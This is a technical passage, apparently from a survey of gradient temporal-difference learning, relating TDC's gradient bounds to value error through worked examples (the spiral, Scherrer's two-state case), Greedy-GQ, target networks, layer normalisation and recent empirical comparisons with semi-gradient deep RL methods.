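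The conditions of Theorem 1 fail at these points because identical units make $A_\theta$ singular, and $J$ need not be continuous there. If the network is smooth, the penalised objective $J_\mu$ is smooth at these points, and its gradient has the same factorisation, with $\omega$ now the solution of the penalised regression. Symmetric saddles are therefore ordinary stationary points of $J_\mu$, so whether the algorithm leaves them is a well-defined question.

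Two units with random initial weights are identical with probability zero, so the argument of Qiu, Ma and colleagues would cover these saddles if they are strict, even when the saddles form curves. Units that start out similar can still take a long time to separate, because the noise that pushes them apart shrinks along with their difference. If the difference starts at $10^{-6}$ and grows by 0.1% per update, it takes about 11,500 updates to reach 0.1. At 0.001% per update, it takes over a million.

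## How close is the learned value function to the true one?

The value estimates can be badly wrong even where the gradient of $J$ is zero. One of the spirals in Wang and colleagues' experiments has a point with $J = 0$ and a root-mean-square value error of 0.75, although all the true values are zero. A small gradient implies accurate values only under further conditions on the value function and the data.

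### From the gradient to the value error

As the previous section showed, $J(\theta) \le C_\phi^2\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2/(4\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of $M(\theta)$, the matrix that turns $\omega(\theta)$ into the gradient. A small gradient therefore guarantees a small $J$ only if $\sigma$ is well above zero.

A small $J$ in turn guarantees a small Bellman error only if the tangent plane contains nearly all of that error. The projection splits the Bellman error into two parts at right angles, so by Pythagoras

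$$\|TV_\theta - V_\theta\|_D^2 = J(\theta) + e_\theta^2,$$

where $e_\theta$ is the size of the part that the projection removes. If the gradient vectors $\phi_\theta(s)$ of all the states are linearly independent, $e_\theta$ is zero. This requires at least as many parameters as states. With fewer parameters, $e_\theta$ can be large even when $J$ is zero.

The last step goes from the Bellman error to the value error. Because $V^\pi = TV^\pi$,

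$$V^\pi - V_\theta = (TV_\theta - V_\theta) + \gamma P(V^\pi - V_\theta).$$

Multiplying by $P$ replaces each entry with an average over next states, which cannot increase the largest entry. The largest value error is therefore at most the largest Bellman error plus $\gamma$ times itself, so it is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest Bellman error. The same factor holds for the weighted norm $\|\cdot\|_D$ if the data are on-policy. In that case, the steps combine to

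$$\|V_\theta - V^\pi\|_D \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\phi^2\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2}{4\sigma^2} + e_\theta^2}.$$

Suppose $C_\phi = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e_\theta = 0$. Guaranteeing a root-mean-square value error of at most 0.01 then requires a squared gradient of at most $4\times10^{-8}$. Ignoring constants, reaching that at the $1/\sqrt T$ rate takes about $6\times10^{14}$ samples. If $e_\theta$ is 0.1, the bound on the value error is at least 1 for any number of samples.

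With off-policy data, the factor also depends on how well the data cover the states. Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point*, gives a factor of $\sqrt{C}/(1-\gamma)$. To get $C$, divide each transition's probability under the target policy by the share of the data that starts in the transition's destination state, and take the largest result. (The paper's formula uses the departure state's share, but its argument holds only with the destination state's.) When the gentle policy is evaluated on the coin-tossing operator's data, every transition under that policy leads to a working machine, a state that makes up 80% of the data, so $C$ is 1.25 and the factor rises only from 10 to 11.2. But if the target policy leads with certainty to a state that makes up one sample in 10,000, the factor is at least 1,000.

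The bounded importance ratio in Theorem 1 ensures that the behaviour policy can reach every state that the target policy can reach from the states in the data, but the behaviour policy may still visit some of those states rarely.

### Zero projected error on the spiral

The calculation that follows uses the spiral of Wang and colleagues with $a = (0.94, -0.43, 0.18)$, $b = (0.21, -0.52, 0.76)$, $k = 0.866$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. With one parameter, $J$ is zero wherever the average TD update $\mathbb{E}[\delta\phi]$ is zero. If the cycle runs 1 → 2 → 3 → 1, this update is proportional to

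$$-0.1336\cos^2k\theta + 0.0143\cos k\theta\,\sin k\theta + 0.5042\sin^2k\theta.$$

Dividing by $\cos^2k\theta$ gives a quadratic equation in $\tan k\theta$ with solutions −0.529 and 0.501, which correspond to $\theta = -0.562$ and $\theta = 0.536$.

At the second point, the estimates for the three states are 0.99, −0.65 and 0.53. The average TD errors are −0.84, 0.60 and 0.15, so the Bellman equation is far from holding. But the slopes $\phi_\theta(s)$ are −0.11, −0.31 and 0.60, and the products of error and slope are 0.095, −0.187 and 0.092, which sum to zero. The Bellman error is therefore orthogonal to the tangent line, and the projection removes all of it.

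If the cycle runs the other way, the corresponding quadratic has no real solution and $J$ is never zero. However, $J$ still has local minima very close to zero, where $M(\theta) = 0$ and $\omega(\theta) \neq 0$. The table lists two points for each direction, with errors as root mean squares over the three states.

| Cycle | $\theta$ | $J$ | Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 | −0.562 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
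| 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 | 0.536 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 1 → 3 → 2 → 1 | −1.824 | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 1 → 3 → 2 → 1 | 1.803 | $2.0\times10^{-5}$ | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Increasing $\theta$ by $\pi/k$, about 3.63, reverses the sign of all three estimates and multiplies their magnitude by 1.44. Starting from any zero of $J$, each such increase leads to another zero with a larger value error, so the value error at a zero of $J$ can be arbitrarily large.

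Descending $J$ can even make the estimates worse. With the first direction, gradient descent moves $\theta$ from 0.1 to 0.536. $J$ falls from 0.008 to 0, while the value error rises from 0.64 to 0.75. The average TD update points the other way and leads to $\theta = -0.562$, where the value error is 0.42.

The contrast is sharper with the second direction, where the average TD update is negative everywhere, so ordinary TD keeps moving inward towards the correct values. Gradient descent on $J$ from $\theta = 0$ stops at $\theta = -1.824$, with a value error of 0.46. This calculation leaves out sampling noise, but it shows that the convergent method can settle on wrong values in a problem where TD would find the right ones.

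### Linear fixed points

Linear functions have a much better guarantee when the data are on-policy. At the TD fixed point, $V_\theta = \Pi TV_\theta$. Write $\Pi V^\pi$ for the best fit to the true values. The difference between the fixed point and the best fit lies in the feature space, and the error of the best fit is at right angles to that space, so

$$\|V_\theta - V^\pi\|_D^2 = \|\Pi TV_\theta - \Pi TV^\pi\|_D^2 + \|\Pi V^\pi - V^\pi\|_D^2.$$

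The first term on the right is at most $\gamma^2\|V_\theta - V^\pi\|_D^2$, because projecting never lengthens a vector and $T$ shrinks differences by at least the factor $\gamma$ in this norm. Rearranging gives

$$\|V_\theta - V^\pi\|_D \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\,\|\Pi V^\pi - V^\pi\|_D,$$

a bound that Scherrer credits to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, among others. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the fixed point's error is at most 2.3 times the smallest error that the features allow, and for $\gamma = 0.99$ it is at most 7.1 times.

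No such bound holds for the non-linear $J$. In the spiral example, the data are on-policy and the error approaches zero as $\theta\to-\infty$, so a bound proportional to the smallest achievable error would require zero error wherever $J$ is zero. But $J$ is zero at points with errors of 0.42 and 0.75.

Off-policy data remove the guarantee even for linear functions. Scherrer's example has two equally weighted states with estimates $\theta$ and $2\theta$. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. With rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the TD fixed point is

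$$\theta = \frac{r_1 + 2r_2}{5-6\gamma}.$$

The denominator vanishes at $\gamma = 5/6$. With $\gamma = 0.83$, just below this value, and rewards $r_1 = 1$ and $r_2 = 0$, the true values are 1 and 0. The best fit is 0.2 and 0.4, with a root-mean-square error of 0.63. At the TD fixed point, the estimates are 50 and 100, with an error of 79, even though $J$ is exactly zero. Minimising the unprojected Bellman error gives estimates of −1.2 and −2.4, with an error of 2.3.

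The fixed point's error is about 124 times that of the best fit here, and Scherrer shows that this ratio does not depend on the rewards. If we choose the rewards so that the best fit is off by only 0.01, the fixed point is still off by about 1.2. The ratio grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 5/6. Kolter (2011), in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD*, makes the more general point that with off-policy data, the TD solution can be arbitrarily far from the true values even when a close fit exists. The TD solution's error is zero, however, if the features can represent the true values perfectly and the fixed point is unique.

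TDC does not solve this problem, because for linear functions it converges to the same fixed point as TD. Kolter instead restricts the data distribution. For a certain convex set of off-policy distributions, the solution has guarantees similar to those for on-policy distributions, and an algorithm can reweight its samples to stay within that set.

### The Bellman error as a stand-in for the value error

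Dropping the projection and minimising the Bellman error itself would remove $e_\theta$ from the bound, but the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ would remain. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that the Bellman error is a poor measure of accuracy even without a projection.

One reason is that value errors of the same sign partly cancel in the Bellman error. Under the gentle policy, a working machine is worth 10 and a broken one 9. Estimates of 11 and 10 are both too high by 1, but the Bellman errors are only −0.1 each. Estimates of 11 and 8 are also off by 1 each, but the Bellman error for the broken machine is 1.9. In general, if the average absolute Bellman error is 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the average absolute value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

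(Fujimoto and colleagues state this range for discounted visits from the starting states, where the upper limit can fail. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the machine starts broken, and the Bellman error is 0 on that day and 1 afterwards. The average Bellman error is 0.9 and the average value error is 9.9, but the limit would be 9. The range is correct for the long-run distribution of the target policy.)

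A second problem is that, when data are missing, value estimates can satisfy the Bellman equation on every observed transition and still be wrong. Suppose all rewards are zero, so the true values are zero, and the data set contains a single transition, from state 1 to state 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, estimates of $9$ for state 1 and $10$ for state 2 satisfy the equation exactly on that transition. So do estimates of $900$ and $1{,}000$, because the data include no transition out of state 2 to constrain its value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that such errors can occur whenever the target policy can reach a state-action pair that is missing from the data.

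The experiments used five simulated robot tasks with deterministic dynamics, so the TD error equals the Bellman error, which avoids the double-sampling problem. The target policy was a fully trained deterministic agent, and the behaviour policy was the same agent with added noise. At noise level 0.1, for example, the behaviour policy took a random action 10% of the time and otherwise added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the agent's action.

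They compared two ways of training a network. Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) does gradient descent on the squared TD error, like Baird's residual gradient algorithm. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) trains the network to match targets from a frozen earlier copy of itself and updates that copy periodically. The table gives results for two of the tasks. The Bellman error is a mean square, and the value error is a mean absolute error divided by the average true value.

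| Task | Noise | BRM, Bellman error | BRM, value error | FQE, Bellman error | FQE, value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | none | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid | none | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Humanoid | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

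On Humanoid with a noise level of 0.1, FQE had a Bellman error 260 times as large as BRM's but a value error 23 times smaller. FQE was more accurate than BRM on every off-policy data set in all five tasks.

To separate the effect of cancellation from that of missing data, Fujimoto and colleagues also trained networks on a single complete on-policy trajectory of 1,000 steps. With BRM, the average value error was 38 to 77 times the average Bellman error, depending on the task, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 times for networks trained directly on the observed returns. BRM's value errors were similar from one step to the next, so they nearly cancelled in the Bellman error.

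The Bellman error was more useful for comparing networks trained with the same algorithm. Among BRM networks, its correlation with the value error was between 0.74 and 0.99 when the test data was on-policy, but negative in all five tasks when the test data had noise level 0.1.

These results are relevant to TDC because $J$ is never larger than the mean-square Bellman error on the same data. The BRM networks with low Bellman errors therefore also had low values of $J$, and monitoring $J$ would not have revealed how inaccurate they were. But the experiments did not include TDC, so they do not show how accurate its solutions would have been. They also used fixed data sets, whereas Theorem 1 assumes that new samples keep arriving, and these eventually fill gaps in the data if the importance ratios are bounded.

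Later work on choosing between value functions reaches a similar but less sweeping conclusion. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) describes the evidence for using Bellman errors as mixed. Some studies found that choosing the candidate with the smallest TD error worked poorly, while others built selection methods with theoretical guarantees under strong assumptions or in special settings. The paper finds that selecting by Bellman error generally needs stricter conditions than estimating each policy's return from the data. Selecting by Bellman error does have a practical advantage, because ordinary cross-validation can tune the model that estimates the error.

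### A projection onto a fixed set of functions

Patterson and colleagues replace the tangent plane, which moves with $\theta$, with a fixed set of functions. Their generalised projected Bellman error is

$$\|\Pi_{\mathcal H}(TV_\theta - V_\theta)\|_D^2,$$

where $\Pi_{\mathcal H}$ finds the nearest function in a fixed convex set $\mathcal H$. If $\mathcal H$ contains every function, this is the mean-square Bellman error. If $\mathcal H$ contains the linear functions of the same features as the value estimate, it is the linear MSPBE.

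The choice of $\mathcal H$ involves a trade-off. For any estimate $V_\theta$, Patterson and colleagues bound the value error by

$$\|V_\theta - V^\pi\|_D \le K\,\big(\|\Pi_{\mathcal H}(TV_\theta - V_\theta)\|_D + e_{\mathcal H}(\theta)\big).$$

Here $e_{\mathcal H}(\theta)$ is the distance from the Bellman error to the nearest function in $\mathcal H$, and $K$ is the norm of $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ for on-policy data. Enlarging $\mathcal H$ reduces $e_{\mathcal H}$ but increases the projected error. It can also bring back the weaknesses of the Bellman error. In Sutton and colleagues' example with states A1 and A2, an $\mathcal H$ containing functions that differ between those states would again push the estimates for B and C away from their correct values.

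In the spiral example, the Bellman error at $\theta = 0.536$ is 0.60, but its projection onto the tangent line is zero, so the point looks like a solution. If $\mathcal H$ contained every function of the three states, the generalised objective would include the whole error and the point would no longer look like a solution. It can therefore remove false solutions if $\mathcal H$ is rich enough to express the Bellman error at those points.

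Patterson and colleagues also bound the error at a fixed point when $\mathcal H$ is the set $\mathcal F$ of value functions that the approximation can represent. The bound uses two constants. The first, $c_D$, is the most that $\gamma P$ can stretch any vector in the norm $\|\cdot\|_D$. The second, $c_{\mathcal F}$, is the most that $\gamma P$ followed by the projection can stretch the difference between two representable functions. If $c_D$ is below 1, the fixed point's error is at most $1/(1-c_D)$ times the smallest error in $\mathcal F$. If $c_D$ is 1 or more but $c_{\mathcal F}$ is below 1, the factor is

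$$\frac{1+c_D}{1-c_{\mathcal F}}.$$

In Scherrer's example with $\gamma = 0.83$, $c_D$ is 1.17 and $c_{\mathcal F}$ is $1.2\gamma = 0.996$, so the bound's factor is about 540, while the actual ratio was 124. The bound is loose here, but it becomes infinite at the same discount factor as the fixed point's error, $\gamma = 5/6$, where $c_{\mathcal F}$ reaches 1.

This theorem requires $\mathcal F$ to be convex, meaning that the average of two representable functions is also representable. Linear functions satisfy this. Patterson and colleagues argue that the assumption is not too restrictive because many classes of neural networks fit into convex function spaces. But the functions that a single network of fixed size can represent generally do not form a convex set, because representing the average of two networks' outputs usually takes a network twice as large. The spiral is not convex either,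 because the midpoint of two of its points usually lies off the curve.

### Reweighting the states

The weights in the objective can matter more than the choice between projected and unprojected errors. Patterson and colleagues recommend considering emphatic weights, which come from an algorithm called emphatic TD. In the simplest version, the weight of a state is its expected discounted number of visits when the target policy starts from the states in the behaviour policy's data:

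$$f^\top = d^\top + \gamma\,d^\top P + \gamma^2d^\top P^2 + \dots$$

It follows that $\gamma f^\top P = f^\top - d^\top$, which is smaller than $f^\top$ in every entry. So $\gamma P$ multiplies the length of any vector, measured with these weights, by at most $\sqrt\gamma$. For linear functions, the Pythagoras argument above then shows that the fixed point's error is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ times the smallest possible error, with both errors measured in the new weights. This factor is about 3.2 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

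In Scherrer's example, the emphatic weights are 0.5 for state 1 and 5.38 for state 2, because the target policy spends all its later time in state 2. These weights move the fixed point from $\theta = 50$ to $\theta = 0.15$, where the estimated values of the two states are 0.15 and 0.30. Measured with the original equal weights, the error falls from 79 to 0.64, close to the lowest possible error of 0.63.

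Patterson and colleagues found the same pattern in less contrived problems. They used a random walk with 19 states, $\gamma = 0.99$ and four kinds of linear features, including the last layers of randomly initialised networks. For each kind, they generated a million random settings, each with a random target policy and behaviour policy, and computed the solutions exactly. The projected error with the behaviour policy's weights, as in the TDC theorem, gave the least accurate solutions on average, even when they measured accuracy with the same weights. Emphatic weights gave the most accurate solutions on that measure. When they measured accuracy with the target policy's weights, also using those weights in the objective was slightly better. The unprojected Bellman error showed no apparent advantage.

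## What does the result say about learning to act and about deep reinforcement learning?

The TDC theorem covers evaluating a fixed policy. An agent that learns to act changes its policy whenever its value estimates change, so the values it is trying to learn change too. Greedy-GQ, an algorithm for that problem, has a bound of the same order as TDC's, but only with linear features. Neither bound covers the deep reinforcement learning algorithms in common use.

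### When the policy depends on the estimates

To choose between actions, an agent needs a value for each one. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Q-learning, the classic method, moves its estimate $Q_\theta(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q_\theta(s',a')$. Like TD, it can diverge with function approximation.

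Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues (2010), in *Toward Off-Policy Learning Control with Function Approximation*, proposed Greedy-GQ as a gradient-based alternative. Its estimates are linear, $Q_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, and its target policy $\pi_\theta$ depends on them. The objective is the MSPBE for that policy,

$$J(\theta) = \|\Pi T^{\pi_\theta}Q_\theta - Q_\theta\|_\mu^2,$$

where $T^{\pi_\theta}$ is the Bellman operator for $\pi_\theta$ and $\mu$ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the data.

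A greedy policy always picks the action with the highest estimate, so it can change abruptly with $\theta$. The finite-sample analyses need a smooth policy, such as the softmax policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\sigma Q_\theta(s,a)}$. If there are two actions and their estimates differ by 0.1, the softmax policy picks the one with the higher estimate 73% of the time for $\sigma = 10$ and 99.995% of the time for $\sigma = 100$.

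Let $\bar V_\theta(s')$ be the average of $Q_\theta(s',a')$ over the actions of $\pi_\theta$, and let $\delta = r + \gamma\bar V_\theta(s') - Q_\theta(s,a)$. The updates are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\omega &\leftarrow \omega + \beta\,(\delta - \phi^\top\omega)\,\phi,\\
\theta &\leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(\delta\phi - \gamma(\phi^\top\omega)\,\nabla\bar V_\theta(s')\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

These are the linear TDC updates with $\nabla\bar V_\theta(s')$ in place of $\phi'$. They need no importance ratio because the algorithm averages over the next action. Because the features are fixed, there is no curvature term and the matrix $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$ stays constant, so a user can check that the matrix is non-singular before learning starts, which is impossible for a network.

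The objective is still non-convex, because $\theta$ also determines the policy. Suppose that state 1 offers no choice and leads to state 2 without a reward. In state 2, action L earns 0 and action R earns 1, and either ends the episode. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, let the estimates be $\theta$ for state 1, $4\theta$ for L and $-\theta/2$ for R, and let the behaviour policy choose R 90% of the time. With a greedy target policy, $J$ is zero at two points:

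| $\theta$ | Estimate for L | Estimate for R | Greedy action | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.137 | −0.55 | 0.07 | R | 1 |
| 0.581 | 2.32 | −0.29 | L | 0 |

Between them, $J$ rises to a peak of 0.036 at $\theta = 0$. Gradient descent from any positive $\theta$ therefore ends with the wrong action, even though $J$ reaches its lowest possible value.

### Rates for Greedy-GQ

The 2010 paper proves that Greedy-GQ converges with probability one to the set of stationary points of $J$ if the step sizes shrink suitably. The behaviour policy must stay fixed, so the agent never acts on what it is learning, which Maei and colleagues call "latent learning".

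Wang and Zou (2020) gave the first convergence rate for Greedy-GQ in *Finite-sample Analysis of Greedy-GQ with Linear Function Approximation under Markovian Noise*. Xu and Liang improved it with mini-batches. Wang, Zhou and Zou (2022), who also proved the TDC theorem, then obtained the same order with one sample per update in *Finite-Time Error Bounds for Greedy-GQ*. In this table, $\varepsilon$ bounds the expected squared gradient of $J$, and the data come from a single trajectory.

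| Analysis | Samples per update | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zou | 1 | $\varepsilon^{-3}$, times logarithms |
| Xu and Liang | order $1/\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Wang, Zhou and Zou | 1 | $\varepsilon^{-2}\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ |

The improvement in the last row comes from bounding the tracking error in terms of the gradient, as in the TDC proof. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the sample count falls from a million to 10,000.

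Greedier policies make the constants worse. Wang and Zou show that the softmax probabilities change at a rate of at most $2\sigma$, and their gradients at a rate of at most $8\sigma^2$. A larger $\sigma$ makes the policy greedier, and raising it from 10 to 100 increases the second limit from 800 to 80,000. Both limits become infinite for a fully greedy policy. Convergence was also slower for greedier policies in Wang and Zou's experiments.

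None of these bounds covers a non-linear $Q_\theta$. *Nonlinear Distributional Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning* (2018), which extends Greedy-GQ to predict whole distributions of returns, states that it has no convergence guarantee for non-linear control, and no later proof seems to provide one. Extending the TDC proof looks feasible, because $\bar V_\theta$ is smooth if $Q_\theta$ meets the TDC theorem's smoothness conditions and the policy is a softmax. But the extended proof would also need the non-singularity assumption, which networks generally violate.

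### What deep methods do differently

The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from pixels, shows how far practice is from the theorem. It trains a network with Q-learning updates, which are semi-gradient updates because they treat the target as fixed, as TD's do. A target network, an older copy of the network, supplies the values of the next states. DQN refreshes this copy periodically, while many later algorithms update it as a slow running average.

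DQN also stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it. The buffer mixes data from many earlier policies, and the mixture changes as the agent improves. The TDC theorem instead assumes one fixed behaviour policy.

Most deep methods also use an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which gives each parameter its own step size based on recent gradients. Varying the step size can change where TD converges as well as how fast. Elelimy and White prove for linear on-policy TD that a state-dependent step size can act like a different weighting of the states. The effect can be large with off-policy data. In Scherrer's two-state example with $\gamma = 0.83$, doubling the step size in state 2 moves the fixed point from $\theta = 50$ to about 1.4, where the best fit is 0.2.

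Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another popular method, trains on fresh data from its current policy instead of a large buffer. It still trains its value network with semi-gradient updates, and its policy keeps changing. The $O(1/\sqrt T)$ bound therefore applies to neither DQN nor PPO.

### Guarantees for target networks

*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) analyses target networks for evaluating a fixed policy, including with non-linear functions and off-policy data. It treats all the updates between two refreshes of the target network as a single update of that network. If the step sizes shrink to zero, the target network does not improve long-run stability, so TD with a target network still diverges whenever TD without one does.

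Fellows and colleagues prove convergence with step sizes that stay above zero, in cases where TD is unstable. They require, among other things, independent samples, updates that have bounded variance and change at a bounded rate, and a well-chosen refresh interval. They also add a regularisation term that leaves the TD fixed points unchanged.

The spiral example violates the bounded-rate condition, and a target network does not stop TD from diverging there. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.05$, if gradient descent runs to convergence on each frozen target, it stops at a nearby local minimum, which raises $\theta$ by about 1.12 and lengthens the vector of estimates by 6%. This repeats every time the target is refreshed, so the estimates still diverge. A search of the whole curve for the best fit would instead move almost two turns inward and roughly halve the estimates. Frozen targets help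 here only if the fitting step finds a global minimum, which gradient descent on a network is not guaranteed to do.

The guarantees for learning to act mostly concern linear features. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a version of Q-learning with a target network and truncation, which caps the value estimates. It needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the values beyond what the features make unavoidable. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) studies target networks without truncation, but in a deterministic model with no sampling noise.

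### Layer normalisation

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, instead stabilise TD by adding layer normalisation to the network. This subtracts the layer's mean from each hidden unit's output and divides the result by the layer's standard deviation. With the scaling in their analysis, the vector of normalised outputs has length at most 1, however large the earlier weights are.

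This limits the instability from off-policy data. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the rates at which the current and next estimates change when the final-layer weights move in some direction. TD's expected update can push the weights further in that direction only if $\gamma xx' - x^2$ is positive on average. If $x'$ cannot exceed $L$, this expression is at most $(\gamma L/2)^2$, whatever policy produced the data. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 1$, the limit is 0.245, and a penalty on the final-layer weights slightly stronger than that cancels the push.

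The resulting theorem shows that the mean squared distance to a TD fixed point goes to zero for a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer. It allows off-policy data from a single trajectory, but it requires smooth activation functions, a bounded parameter set, shrinking step sizes and a penalty on all the weights. It gives no convergence rate.

A more serious limitation is that the fixed point the theorem guarantees is useless if the parameter set contains zero. When all weights are zero, layer normalisation outputs zero, so the gradient with respect to the final weights is zero. The gradient with respect to the earlier weights is also zero because the final weights are zero, and the penalty adds nothing. Zero is therefore always a fixed point of the penalised update. The stability condition in the proof allows only one fixed point, so the network must converge to an estimate of zero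 for every state and action, whatever the rewards.

The experiments are more encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover most of them because they use layer normalisation without the penalty. Gallici and colleagues' algorithm, PQN, is a form of Q-learning that has no target network or large replay buffer and collects data from many copies of the environment in parallel. On all 57 Atari games, with three independent training runs, it matched the median score of Rainbow, a strong DQN variant, after 400 million frames. Training was about 50 times faster, although Rainbow needed slightly less data. In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, a recurrent version scored 16%, against 15.3% for PPO. On Baird's star, layer normalisation with a small penalty prevented divergence, and most of the stabilising effect came from normalisation.

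PQN still uses semi-gradient updates, so these results show that deep TD can be stable in practice without a gradient correction.

### How gradient TD performs with networks

The gradient methods that researchers now test on networks leave out the curvature term of the TDC theorem. A second network $f$ predicts the TD error, and the value network's update is

$$\delta\,\phi_\theta(s) - \gamma f(s)\,\phi_\theta(s').$$

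TDRC penalises the weights of $f$, and QRC is its counterpart for learning to act. Patterson and colleagues tested this approach on four control tasks and reported that its results were more stable across runs and less sensitive to settings.

Elelimy and colleagues extended it in 2025 to $\lambda$-returns, which average predictions over many future steps and give distant steps less weight. Their Gradient PPO replaces PPO's value update with TDRC($\lambda$). Their QRC($\lambda$) uses eligibility traces to learn from each transition as it arrives, without a replay buffer. Elelimy and colleagues list the convergence of TDC($\lambda$) and TDRC($\lambda$) as an open question.

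In a newer comparison, published in November 2026, Elelimy and White gave a gradient method and its semi-gradient counterpart the same new optimiser, FSD, which scales each parameter's step by how strongly that parameter affects the network's output. The final results in both papers come from 30 seeds on simulated robots (MuJoCo) and simplified Atari games (MinAtar).

| Year | Tasks | Gradient method | Baseline | Outcome |
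|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 MuJoCo | Gradient PPO | PPO | better on Ant and HalfCheetah, similar on Walker and Hopper |
| 2025 | 5 MinAtar | QRC($\lambda$) | Q($\lambda$) and StreamQ | better on all five |
| 2026 | 7 MuJoCo | ARC($\lambda$) with FSD | AC($\lambda$) with FSD | equal or worse on all seven |
| 2026 | 5 MinAtar | QRC($\lambda$) with FSD | Q($\lambda$) with FSD | similar overall |

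StreamQ is a semi-gradient method that also learns without a buffer. ARC($\lambda$) and AC($\lambda$) learn a policy alongside a value function, but only ARC($\lambda$) has the gradient correction.

The 2025 PPO comparison was somewhat biased towards the gradient method, because Elelimy and colleagues tuned Gradient PPO but ran PPO with its default settings. They tuned QRC($\lambda$) and Q($\lambda$) in the same way, so QRC($\lambda$)'s advantage over Q($\lambda$) is stronger evidence for the correction. A year later, this advantage had largely disappeared under the better optimiser, as Elelimy and White suggest.

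In the tests, the choice of optimiser mattered more than the gradient correction. AC($\lambda$) failed to learn the Humanoid task with plain SGD or with a straightforward use of Adam, but it learned with FSD. With FSD, both methods tested on MinAtar scored higher than DQN on Seaquest, about the same on Freeway and Space Invaders, and lower on Asterix and Breakout.

These benchmarks measure how much reward the agents earn, not whether their value estimates are accurate. Ordinary TD also does not visibly diverge on most of them, so they provide little evidence about the cases for which gradient methods were invented.

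### Why gradient methods remain uncommon

Gradient TD needs a second set of weights, and usually a second step size to tune. Importance ratios add variance when the data is off-policy. Learning can also be slow at first, especially with GTD2. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners complain that gradient TD is complex and performs poorly, and that they prefer off-policy TD with heuristics that reduce variance.

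Advocates have answers to several of these complaints. TDRC uses one step size for both sets of weights, and a penalty coefficient of 1 has worked across several problems. Elelimy and colleagues report that Gradient PPO processes as many steps per second as PPO, because it can compute the values and gradients for a whole sequence in parallel.

The variance problem is harder to dismiss. Gradient PPO avoids importance ratios by using on-policy data, but a gradient correction matters most when learning is off-policy. TDRC is also a compromise with TD. As its penalty grows, the predicted TD error shrinks towards zero and the update approaches ordinary TD. In Elelimy and colleagues' tests, TDRC worked better than unpenalised TDC($\lambda$), which worked better than GTD2($\lambda$).

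Researchers are still extending gradient methods. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) adapts QRC($\lambda$) to recurrent networks, for tasks where the agent sees only part of the state. But the newest comparison gives practitioners little reason to switch if their semi-gradient method already learns reliably.

### What a practitioner can check

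A user of TDC can test for several of the problems in this theory by pausing the updates of $\theta$ and collecting fresh transitions.

**Gradient norm.** Squaring an average of noisy updates overestimates the squared gradient. If the noise has variance 1, an average over 10,000 independent samples adds 0.0004 to the estimate of $\|\nabla J\|^2$, which can hide a small gradient. The remedy is to split the data in half, fit $\omega$ and average the $\theta$ updates separately in each half, and take four times the inner product of the two averages. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it mostly cancels. (The factor of four is there because the average update is $-\tfrac12\nabla J$.)

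The average of $(\phi^\top\omega)^2$ slightly overestimates the objective $J$ because of noise in $\omega$. Fitting $\omega$ on one half of the data and averaging $\rho\delta\,\phi^\top\omega$ over the other half avoids this, because random errors in $\omega$ then cancel on average.

**The smallest eigenvalue of $A_\theta$** is zero if the network has more parameters than there are states. Otherwise, the diagonal entries of $A_\theta$, which are upper bounds on the eigenvalue, can give a warning that it is near zero. This takes little extra computation, because each entry is the mean squared slope of the estimates with respect to one parameter, which FSD already tracks as a running average. An entry near zero can mean that a unit has saturated, in which case a small gradient is not evidence that the estimates are accurate.

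**Monte Carlo returns.** The most direct test of accuracy is to run the target policy from a sample of states and compare the discounted rewards with the estimates. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, stopping after 459 steps leaves out at most 1 of a possible total of 100. Returns are noisy, so a large gap on a single run may just be chance. If a simulator can restart from the same state, two independent runs with returns $G_1$ and $G_2$ solve this problem, because the average of

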